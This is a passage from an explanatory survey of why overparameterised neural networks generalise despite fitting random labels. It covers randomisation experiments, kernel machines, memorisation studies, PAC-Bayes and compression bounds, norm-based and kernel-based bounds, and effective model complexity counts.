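With real labels, the choice of architecture affected test accuracy more than regularisation did. On CIFAR-10, Inception with no regularisation had a test accuracy of 85.75%, while AlexNet with both random crops and weight decay reached 81.22%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy.

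### The argument against capacity as an explanation

Sterkenburg and colleagues reconstruct the theoretical argument that follows from these results. In terms of CIFAR-10, it runs as follows:

1. If the functions that training can reach form a class of low capacity, the gap is small with high probability for every source of data, including one with random labels.
2. When labels are random, every classifier has an error of 90% on new data.
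3. With low capacity, the training error on random labels would therefore also have to be close to 90%.
4. The training error was zero or nearly zero, so the class does not have low capacity.
5. The same networks, trained in the same way, generalise well on real labels.

Low capacity therefore cannot be the reason that networks able to fit random labels generalise well. The argument is most persuasive for Inception, whose gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points, or 11 with random crops. It is less persuasive for an MLP with a gap of 48 points, because that network generalised much less well.

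The argument also applies to some measures that do not involve a class of functions, such as uniform stability. Uniform stability limits how much a trained model's loss on any example can change when one training example changes. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the randomisation study, had previously worked with Yoram Singer on a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why the same network has a gap of 14 points on real labels and 90 points on random ones.

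Even if capacity does not explain why the generalisation gap is small on real labels, it could still help to rank networks by gap. We cannot tell from the table above whether it does, because the random-label accuracies are at their maximum and so do not distinguish the networks.

### Objections to the argument

Low capacity is sufficient for a small generalisation gap but not necessary, so the experiments do not contradict any theorem. Other theorems show that learners with high capacity must sometimes fail, but Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that these rely on a badly chosen source of data, which CIFAR-10 need not be. They add that the gap of a trained function depends only on that function, the training set and the source of the data, and not on the other functions that the network could have represented.

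They give an example with linear models. If a model has more features than there are examples in the training and test sets combined, and some setting of its weights labels both sets correctly, then settings with arbitrarily large weights also do so. The same model can fit any other labels on the training set if the training inputs are linearly independent. So even in one of the simplest kinds of model, the capacity to memorise random labels is compatible with good generalisation.

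A second objection is that the argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the training labels. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes bounds that consider only the functions in a class that fit the observed data well. This set can be much smaller than the whole class, so the bound can be informative for a network with zero training error, as long as the best possible classifier makes few errors, which may be true for photographs of cats and trucks.

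Belkin nevertheless considers such explanations implausible because of earlier experiments with kernel machines, which predict an input's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The kernel is the formula for similarity. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is smooth, while the Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-z\|/\sigma)$, has a sharp peak where $x = z$. A kernel machine using either one can fit any labels exactly if no two training inputs are identical.

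Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained kernel machines to zero training error on six real datasets and found that they did well on test data. They then added label noise. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels in a problem with $k$ classes is random, the best possible classifier has an error of

$$\epsilon\,\frac{k-1}{k} + (1-\epsilon)\,E^*,$$

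where $E^*$ is its error without the added noise. For ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.8$, this is at least 72%. On MNIST, the kernel machines stayed close to the best possible error and well below the 90% of random guessing, even with this much noise. Their training error was zero, so an informative bound on their gap would have to lie in the narrow range between 72% and 90%. Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound based on complexity that was precise enough.

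These results also show that the ceiling is not unique to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a Gaussian kernel could fit all the CIFAR-10 training labels, with a test error of 46% on raw pixels. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with random filters, the test error fell to 17%. Both versions can fit any labels, but their gaps between training and test error differ by 29 points.

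### Speed does not separate good kernels from bad ones

Experiments on kernel machines also test whether training speed predicts generalisation. Belkin and colleagues counted how many epochs each kernel needed to reach zero training error on three datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TIMIT (speech recordings).

| Dataset | Laplacian, real labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, real labels | Gaussian, random labels |
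|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Gaussian kernel took about 125 times as many epochs as the Laplacian kernel to fit random labels on MNIST, and about 50 times as many on SVHN. But the two kernels performed very similarly on test data, with or without added label noise. Both had zero training error, so their generalisation gaps were similar too. The speed at which a kernel machine fits random labels is therefore a poor predictor of its gap, at least for this pair of kernels.

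### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the experimental results but argues that they don't require a new theory. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise exactly, but on data from a simple curve it relies on the lower powers and generalises reasonably well. He also reports that a Gaussian process, a probabilistic method closely related to kernel machines, reproduces the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, with no training error and a test error that rises steadily as more labels are corrupted.

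Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension cannot explain these results, because they penalise a model for every function it could represent. He argues that older tools, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, can explain them because they account for which functions a learner is biased towards. The disagreement is therefore over whether the failure of capacity measures was a new finding, and his argument does not show that the capacity to fit random labels predicts generalisation.

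*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of Zhang and colleagues' paper, reports the same experiments but turns the randomisation test into a general criterion. If a proposed measure of generalisation has the same value on real data and on randomised data, then "it could not possibly be a good measure of generalization". Random-label capacity fails this test, while the surplus can pass. But a measure can pass and still be useless for ranking. For example, a measure that was 0 for every network on real labels and 1 on random labels would pass, but it could not rank networks trained on real labels.

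The 2021 version makes a more cautious claim about theory. In the original, the experiments ruled out "all of" VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as explanations, but now they rule out "several standard generalization bounds". The conclusion also drops a statement that nobody had yet found a formal measure under which large networks are simple. A new survey section covers tighter bounds, the implicit preferences of training algorithms, and double descent. Wilson complains that it gives PAC-Bayes only one sentence.

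### How fitting noise differs from fitting real data

A network that can memorise random labels might also memorise real ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for differences between the two kinds of training, using MLPs on MNIST and small CNNs on CIFAR-10. They defined effective capacity as the set of functions that a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ can return on some dataset:

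$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \{h \mid \text{there is a dataset } \mathcal{D} \text{ with } h \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})\}.$$

Because the definition allows any dataset, it includes functions that the algorithm returns only when it trains on noise.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" describes an experiment that trained an MLP for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each example. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, which would not be expected if networks stored every example separately. With random inputs, the variation between examples was no greater than chance would produce. Random labels fell in between, which suggests that the networks still used some patterns that the images share.

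Arpit and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the noise, so the networks had learned general patterns before memorising the wrong labels. During memorisation, tiny changes to the pixels could alter the predicted class of a sharply growing share of held-out images. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned function had become more complex.

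Arpit and colleagues found that capacity mattered more for noise than for real data. On MNIST, an MLP with 4,096 units per layer came close to the best held-out accuracy, but larger networks did better when some of the examples were noise. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, they found no relation between capacity and held-out accuracy. Smaller networks took more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy, as did networks trained on larger datasets, and both increases were greater when the data contained noise.

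Finally, they varied the type and strength of regularisation and compared training accuracy on random labels with the best held-out accuracy on real ones. Dropout was the most effective at hindering memorisation without harming performance on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes. A change in training procedure can therefore greatly reduce a network's capacity to fit random labels while barely changing its held-out accuracy, which is evidence against capacity as a predictor of test accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the gap between training and test accuracy, because a regulariser can also change the training error on real labels.

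Arpit and colleagues concluded that notions of capacity that don't depend on the dataset are unlikely to explain generalisation. They agreed with Zhang and colleagues that networks can memorise noise, but did not accept that this ability shows how networks learn real data.

### What memorising networks do on new images

If two networks fit the same random labels perfectly, they could still treat new images differently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 CNNs in each of three conditions on CIFAR-10: real labels, random labels, and images of random pixels. Within each condition, the networks had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for 20 networks is

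$$D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\big[H(\bar{q}) - H(q_i)\big].$$

$q_i$ is the list of class probabilities that network $i$ assigns to an image, $\bar{q}$ is the average of the 20 lists, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero if all networks give the same probabilities, and high if each is confident in a different class.

Networks trained on real labels disagreed little on training or test images. Those trained on random labels ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. With random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked a class independently, and with random labels they disagreed somewhat less.

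This disagreement on new images rules out one simple account of memorisation, in which every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all judge similarity in the same way. Random-label accuracy also gives little information about a network's behaviour on new data, since these networks have the same architecture and the same perfect fit but make different predictions.

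### Width, dataset size and speed

Attri and Guth also trained 240 networks of eight widths (the number of channels or units in each layer) on 3,125 to 50,000 images. Larger datasets needed wider networks, and the logarithm of the width rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the slope was about 0.2 to 0.4 for real labels, 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels.

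A slope of 0.4 means that fitting twice as many images takes a network about 1.3 times as wide. The number of weights in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so at a slope of 0.5 the required number of weights would grow in proportion to the number of images. It grows slightly more slowly than that for random labels, and at least that fast for random pixels. Random-label capacity therefore depends on the images as well as on the network and the training procedure.

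For speed, Attri and Guth recorded how many epochs, and therefore how many presentations of each image, a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For $n$ images and a network four times the base width, the results followed

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

With a fixed batch size and learning rate, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, but $a$ differed. The last two columns below apply the formula with $b = 75{,}000$.

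| Condition | $a$ | Epochs for 3,125 images | Epochs for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an + b$. On this reading, training has a start-up phase of about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 batches of 108 images, whatever the labels. Each image then adds a number of presentations that depends on the condition and is more than three times as high for random labels as for real ones. The ratio of the two training times therefore grows with the size of the dataset. Random labels take about 1.7 times as long as real ones with 3,125 images, and about 3 times as long with 50,000.

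Each image needs fewer presentations as the dataset grows, even when the labels are random and the images are noise. This is surprising because an additional image with an arbitrary label provides no information about the labels of the others. Attri and Guth did not find the cause, but the batch size matters. When they increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, the advantage of larger datasets persisted for random labels. For random pixels, it disappeared at the larger sizes, where the networks did not fully memorise the data within 100 epochs.

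The finding conflicts with that of Arpit and colleagues, whose networks needed more epochs to memorise larger datasets. A shortage of weights is an unlikely explanation, because their MLP had about 20 million weights for at most 50,000 images. The studies used different architectures and images, and measured the time to reach different accuracies (100% and 95%). Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and warn against extrapolating from their formula. Until someone resolves the conflict, comparing how fast two networks fit random labels is meaningful only if both use the same dataset size, batch size and accuracy threshold.

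## Theories that take the real labels into account

The randomisation experiments rule out any explanation of the generalisation gap that depends only on what a network could fit. Theorists responded by studying the solution that training finds for the given labels. When the labels are real, a network that can fit any labels may still reach a solution with special properties. For example, randomly drawn weights may produce that solution unusually often, or it may lie close to the initial weights. Such properties can differ between real and random labels even if the training error is zero on both.

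### Prior probability in place of class size

The simplest generalisation bound covers a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$E_{\text{new}}(f) \le E_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof starts with one function chosen in advance. The probability that its training error understates its true error by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ is at most $\delta$. To cover all the functions at once, the proof divides the permitted failure probability equally among them, so each gets $\delta/|\mathcal{F}|$.

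The shares of $\delta$ need not be equal. Before seeing the training data, the experimenter can choose a prior $P$, which is a probability distribution over the functions, and give each function the share $\delta P(f)$. The shares still add up to $\delta$, and $\ln(1/P(f))$ replaces $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ in the bound. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points for a function with a prior probability of one in a million, and at most 59 points for one with a prior probability of $2^{-50{,}000}$.

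PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to randomised classifiers, which draw their weights afresh from a distribution $Q$ for every prediction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give McAllester's version. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$E_{\text{new}}(Q) \le E_{\text{train}}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

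The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over draws from $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ equals the prior $P$, and large if $Q$ is concentrated on solutions that the prior made improbable. The experimenter may choose $Q$ after training, so $Q$ can depend on the labels.

One choice of $Q$ makes the role of the labels easy to see. Let $C$ be the set of all weight settings that reproduce the training labels, and let $Q$ be the prior restricted to $C$. On $C$, the ratio $Q/P$ is always $1/P(C)$, so

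$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(C)}.$$

The penalty then depends on the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior already fit the training data.

This probability is small for random labels, whatever the prior. With two classes, $n$ inputs have $2^n$ possible labellings, whose probabilities sum to 1. The average probability is $2^{-n}$, and a labelling chosen by coin toss almost never has a much larger one. The KL divergence is therefore at least about $n \ln 2$, so the bound on the error is at least about $\sqrt{(\ln 2)/2}$, or 59%, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing. The bound can be much lower for real labels if the prior favours the kind of rule that produced them.

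The capacity to fit random labels, in contrast, has almost no effect on the bound's prediction. Suppose a prior $P_1$ gives a good bound on photographs but covers only functions that cannot fit random labels. A new prior could give half its probability to $P_1$ and spread the other half over functions that fit every possible labelling. This raises the KL divergence for the photographs by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is negligible with 50,000 examples.

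### Bounds computed for trained networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They trained MLPs on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They suspected that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only where a large region of nearby weights does almost as well. They therefore started from the trained weights and searched for a broad normal distribution $Q$ over weights with a low training error and a small KL divergence from a prior centred on the network's random starting weights.

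They also trained one of the networks, with a single hidden layer of 600 units, on random labels.

| Network with 600 hidden units | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the trained network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error of the randomised network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the error of the randomised network | 16.1% | vacuous |

The 16.1% bound comes from a tighter form of the theorem; the formula above would give about 24%. For random labels, the penalty term alone is 1.352. The KL divergence for those labels is about five times the minimum from the coin-toss argument, $55{,}000 \times \ln 2 \approx 38{,}100$. An imperfect search for $Q$ therefore explains part of the vacuous result, but even a better search could not have produced an informative bound.

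The bounds for all six networks trained on real labels were between 16.1% and 22.3%, while their test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%. The network with the smallest bound tied for the highest test error. The bounds therefore clearly separate real from random labels, but do not rank the networks correctly. They also apply to a randomised network, whose test error was 3.4%, not directly to the original.

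### Compression

A compressed file can take the place of a broad distribution of weights. If a program can rebuild a network from a file of $\ell$ bits, a prior that favours short files gives that network a probability of roughly $2^{-\ell}$, and its KL penalty is about $0.69\,\ell$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used a standard procedure for compressing trained networks to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds at a practical scale. The paper described them as "far from tight", and the bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, for a file of 358 KB.

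Lotfi and colleagues made the network files much smaller. They restricted training to a few random directions in the space of weights, so that a short list of numbers describes the whole network. They rounded these numbers to a few learned values and encoded the common values with fewer bits. Their best MNIST network takes up 0.38 KB, and their ImageNet network takes up 46.3 KB.

The resulting bounds on test error were 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 and about 94% on ImageNet. All are below the error of random guessing, though some only barely. With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% for every number of directions tested. Networks with too few directions could not fit the labels, and once there were enough directions to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the training data.

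The compression bounds also distinguish architectures that random-label accuracy does not. A CNN and an MLP with 500,000 parameters each both had vacuous bounds on shuffled labels, but on real CIFAR-10 labels the CNN compressed better and had the smaller bound. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels, the MLP's bound did not get worse, because an MLP does not rely on how pixels are arranged. The CNN became much harder to compress, and its bound was worse than the MLP's.

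A prior that depends on part of the training data gives much smaller bounds on error, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the data, then used the other part to bound the network's error after a compressed change to it. But the best change was often almost no change, so computing the bound amounted to measuring error on held-out data. They conclude that only bounds with a prior independent of the data account for the whole learning process.

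Even these bounds have weaknesses as explanations. Lotfi and colleagues found that they favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger ones tend to generalise better. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, recomputed them on training sets of different sizes. The KL divergence stayed almost flat as the data grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much of each bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which is far higher than the original network's. The same is true for ImageNet, where a file of 46.3 KB adds at most about 32 percentage points by the formula above, so a bound of 94% implies that the compressed network mislabels well over half of the training images.

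Zhang and Louis prefer a bound calculated from an estimate of $P(C)$, the probability that random weights fit the training data. For a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer CNN) and 10,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST, the bound rose smoothly as they corrupted more of the labels, and stayed close to the test error. It also ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. However, the estimate relies on a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network, so it cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features learned during training.

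### Norms and margins

A norm measures the size of a network's weights. Norms alone are hard to interpret, because doubling all the weights can leave every predicted class unchanged. Once a network fits its training set, further training also tends to increase its weights, since larger outputs keep lowering the loss. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) therefore divided each norm by the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They used the margin that 95% of the training examples exceed.

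One of their measures, for a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ and margin $\gamma$, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_F^2,$$

where $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $i$. In a network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies both the product and $\gamma^2$ by $4^d$, so the measure stays the same. The other measures were the spectral norm, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and two path norms, which combine the products of the weights along every route from input to output.

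Neyshabur and colleagues trained a CNN to zero training error on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, with real or random labels. All four measures were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set. The difference was clearest for the measure above and for the path norm based on squared weights. This matches their expectation that each random label takes up additional capacity, while many real labels follow from patterns the network has already learned.

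Sharpness, the largest increase in training loss that a small change to the weights can cause, did not reliably distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. Smaller networks had lower sharpness with random labels, even though networks trained on real labels generalise better. When Neyshabur and colleagues plotted sharpness against the KL divergence from a PAC-Bayes bound, the curves for real labels were clearly lower. They concluded that sharpness should be combined with a measure of weight size.

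They also tested the measures on networks with the same architecture and 10,000 correctly labelled training images, but different test errors. To produce these networks, they added varying numbers of randomly labelled images to the training set. Every network fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but those trained with more random labels had higher test errors and higher norms divided by the margin. Random-label capacity cannot explain the differences in test error, because it was the same for all the networks.

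The measures did not explain the effect of width. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as Neyshabur and colleagues added more. All the measures fell as the width increased to 128 units. Beyond that, some rose, and the rest no longer explained the improvement once the calculation included the dependence on width that the theory requires.

These theories still use random-label fit, but for a smaller class of functions. A norm-based bound limits the Rademacher complexity, and therefore the random-label fit, of all networks whose norm and margin are at least as good as the trained network's. The architecture may be able to fit any labels even when this smaller class can fit few labelings. The predicted generalisation depends on how large a norm the network needs to fit the real labels, which a test on random labels alone cannot measure.

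The training procedure can change a norm without changing how well the network generalises. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on clothing images with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. At one learning rate, a path norm rose with the share of corrupted labels, but changing the learning rate by a factor of ten reversed the trend. They also proved that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step but very different norms, if the network's output does not depend on the scale of its weights. The separation that Neyshabur and colleagues found may therefore depend on their training settings.

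### Labels and the kernel of a wide network

For very wide networks, one can calculate before training how far the weights must move to fit a given set of labels. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$. They trained only the first layer, by gradient descent on the squared difference between outputs and labels.

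If the hidden layer is wide enough, each weight barely moves, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, describe the result. A network whose output is close to zero at the start ends up computing approximately

$$f(x) = k(x, X)\,k(X, X)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $y$ their labels. The kernel $k$ measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. For the networks of Arora and colleagues and inputs of length 1, the matrix $H$ of these similarities has the entries

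$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i \cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

An entry of $H$ is 1/2 for identical inputs and 0 for perpendicular ones. If no two inputs are parallel, $H$ has an inverse, and a wide enough network can fit any labels.

For labels of ±1, the error on new data is, with high probability, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof first shows that training moves the weights a total distance of about $B = \sqrt{y^\top H^{-1} y}$. It then shows that the networks within a distance $B$ of the starting weights have a Rademacher complexity of at most about $B/\sqrt{2n}$. The standard theorem doubles this complexity, which gives the expression above.

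### A worked example with two eigenvalues

Multiplying an eigenvector of $H$ by $H$ only scales it, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. If the label vector $y$ is a combination of eigenvectors that all have eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $y^\top H^{-1} y = n/\lambda$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$.

For example, 1,000 inputs might form two groups of 500, with $x_i \cdot x_j = 0.9$ for any two inputs in the same group and $x_i \cdot x_j = 0$ for inputs in different groups. The entries of $H$ are then 0.5 on the diagonal, about 0.385 within a group and 0 between groups. $H$ has two distinct eigenvalues, about $0.115 + 500 \times 0.385 = 193$ and about 0.115. Labellings that are constant within each group are eigenvectors with the large eigenvalue. Labellings whose values add up to zero within each group are eigenvectors with the small one.

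| Labels | Eigenvalue | $y^\top H^{-1} y$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for one group, −1 for the other | 193 | 5.2 | 0.10 |
| Half +1 and half −1 within each group | 0.115 | 8,726 | 4.18 (vacuous) |

Both rows use the same network and inputs, and the network fits both sets of labels perfectly. In the first row, the labels follow the main division in the data, so the weights need to change only a little. In the second, the network must give opposite outputs for very similar inputs, so the weights must change much more.

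The eigenvalues also determine the speed of training. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With small steps, the labels in the second row therefore take about 1,700 times as long to fit as those in the first.

Labels assigned by coin toss are almost as bad as those in the second row. On average, only 2 of the 1,000 units of squared label length lie along the large eigenvalue, which gives $y^\top H^{-1} y \approx 8{,}700$. This average is the sum of the reciprocals of all the eigenvalues of $H$. It depends only on the inputs and the kernel, so it is the same whatever the real labels are. Therefore, neither the ability to fit random labels nor the speed of fitting them determines the bound for real labels. As with the norms, the proof still uses random-label fit, through the Rademacher complexity of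 the networks within the distance $B$.

Arora and colleagues tested the measure on two classes of images from MNIST and two from CIFAR-10. The real labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains why networks train more slowly on random labels, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had observed. As Arora and colleagues replaced more of the real labels with random ones, the measure rose and closely followed the trend in test error.

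The theory also suggests a remedy for wrong labels. Hu and colleagues added to the training objective a penalty of $\lambda^2/2$ times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. In very wide networks, the penalty adds $\lambda^2$ to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix before the inversion. With $\lambda^2 = 1$ in the example above, the network would reproduce 99.5% of the division between the groups but only about 10% of any label pattern with the small eigenvalue. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the penalty worked about as well as stopping training early, or better.

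The measure can be calculated before training. It does not depend on the network's width, so it cannot explain why wider networks generalise better than narrower ones. The theorem also requires networks far wider than ordinary ones, with a width that grows as a high power of the number of examples, and it does not cover networks whose features change substantially during training.

### The objection that simple solutions lack a theorem

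Many of these theories hold that, among the solutions that fit the data, training is biased towards simple ones, meaning those with small norms, smooth functions or short descriptions. Researchers often present this as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity in classical learning theory is a property of a class of functions, not of its members. Classical theorems connect a class's low capacity to a small generalisation gap for every source of data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function.

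A class of complex functions can have low capacity. For example, a class might contain only ten functions, each a huge table of arbitrary outputs. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound for a finite class limits their generalisation gap to 0.7 percentage points. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, but the class has infinite VC dimension, so its capacity is unlimited.

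Sterkenburg and colleagues add that whether an individual function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. They argue that it is therefore a substantial assumption that solutions called simple are likely to be right, and that calling them simple makes this assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

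PAC-Bayes bounds are the obvious counterexample, because they apply to individual functions and hold for every source of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the prior gives high probability to solutions that fit the data. Lotfi and colleagues justify such a prior by pointing to how much structure real datasets have. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider this an assumption about the learning problem that itself needs explaining.

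The compressibility of a solution can be measured, so PAC-Bayes theory does not have to assume it. The experimenter chooses a language for describing networks before seeing the data, then measures the length of the compressed network in that language. The theorem turns this length into a generalisation guarantee without assuming that the world is simple. Any language is allowed, but a bad choice gives a vacuous bound. In this respect, PAC-Bayes theory does provide a theorem about individual solutions.

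Wilson takes a similar approach in arguing that deep learning is not mysterious. He says that a flexible model, a loss function that demands a good fit and a preference for simple solutions are enough to reproduce good generalisation with zero training error. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the theorem he relies on is essentially classical structural risk minimisation, with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity. This supports Wilson's claim that the explanation does not need a new theory, but they question whether it covers networks that give up no training accuracy for simplicity.

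The choice of language also matters more in practice than this reply suggests. Translating from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, equal to the length of a translating program. But a 1,000-byte translator would add about 5,500 nats to the KL divergence, more than the total that Dziugaite and Roy found for their 600-unit network on real labels. For datasets of this size, a short description in one language does not guarantee an informative bound in another.

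The reply therefore answers the claim that no theorem exists, but it does not explain why networks trained on real data have short descriptions. The most modest possible explanation that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss is that certain networks suit certain kinds of data. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks' preference for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for tabular data. The shuffled-pixel experiment also supports this explanation, because the same rearrangement of the images made the CNN much harder to compress but did not affect the MLP.

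## Counting how many real and random labels a network can fit

Counting how many examples a network can fit is one way to test whether it suits its data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this by training networks on larger and larger samples, with real or random labels, until the networks could no longer fit every example. On images, the architecture that fitted more random labels for its size also generalised better, contrary to the simple hypothesis that fitting more random labels means generalising worse. A better predictor was the surplus, the percentage by which a network's real-label capacity exceeds its random-label capacity. Networks with a larger surplus tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

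### How the count works

The count is the network's effective model complexity (EMC), the largest sample that the network and its training procedure fit perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues had used this measure earlier to study double descent. The search for one network's EMC on one dataset has four steps:

1. Train the network from random starting weights on a small random sample.
2. If it reaches 100% training accuracy, draw a new, larger sample and train again from new random weights.
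3. If it misses any example, repeat the training three more times with different random seeds.
4. When every attempt at some size has failed, record the largest size that succeeded.

The new weights matter because a network that kept its old ones would start each round with thousands of labels already memorised. The repeats prevent one unlucky run from ending the search, but they also make the EMC the best of four attempts. If one run in six can fit a sample of a given size, four attempts have about an even chance of at least one success, so the EMC can be a size that most single runs fail to fit. Relaxing the required training accuracy from 100% to 98% did not significantly change the results.

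A network can also miss examples because training stopped too soon. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore required each run to pass three checks:

- **Gradient:** the gradient of the loss over all samples must be close to zero, so that small steps no longer change the loss much. Typical gradient sizes varied widely between networks, so the researchers set the threshold by hand for each type, using small samples that the network clearly fitted.
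- **Loss:** the average training loss must have stopped falling for ten consecutive epochs.
- **Curvature:** the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, must have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the network is at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

Nakkiran and colleagues had not checked the curvature. That check matters more when comparing very different architectures, where one kind of network might look less capable only because it trains more slowly. Using the loss check alone would be risky with random labels, since Zhang and colleagues found that the loss takes longer to start falling on them. A run could be counted as a failure during that delay, making the random-label capacity look too small. The gradient check should catch most such cases.

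None of the checks can rule out a better solution, because a run can end in a poor minimum even when other weights would fit every example.

### Escaping the ceiling

In the randomisation experiments, networks with very different generalisation gaps all fitted 50,000 random labels, so random-label accuracy could not be used to distinguish them. Counting avoids this problem by enlarging the dataset until each network can no longer fit it. Two networks that both fit 50,000 random labels might fail at 60,000 and 400,000.

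Counting how many labels a network can fit only works if the dataset has more examples than the network can fit. Standard image datasets are too small for many networks, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create ImageNet-20MS, which has 20 million synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels in ten classes. Most of the main results come from this dataset. They did not use data augmentation, because training on altered copies of images would make it unclear how many examples a network had fitted.

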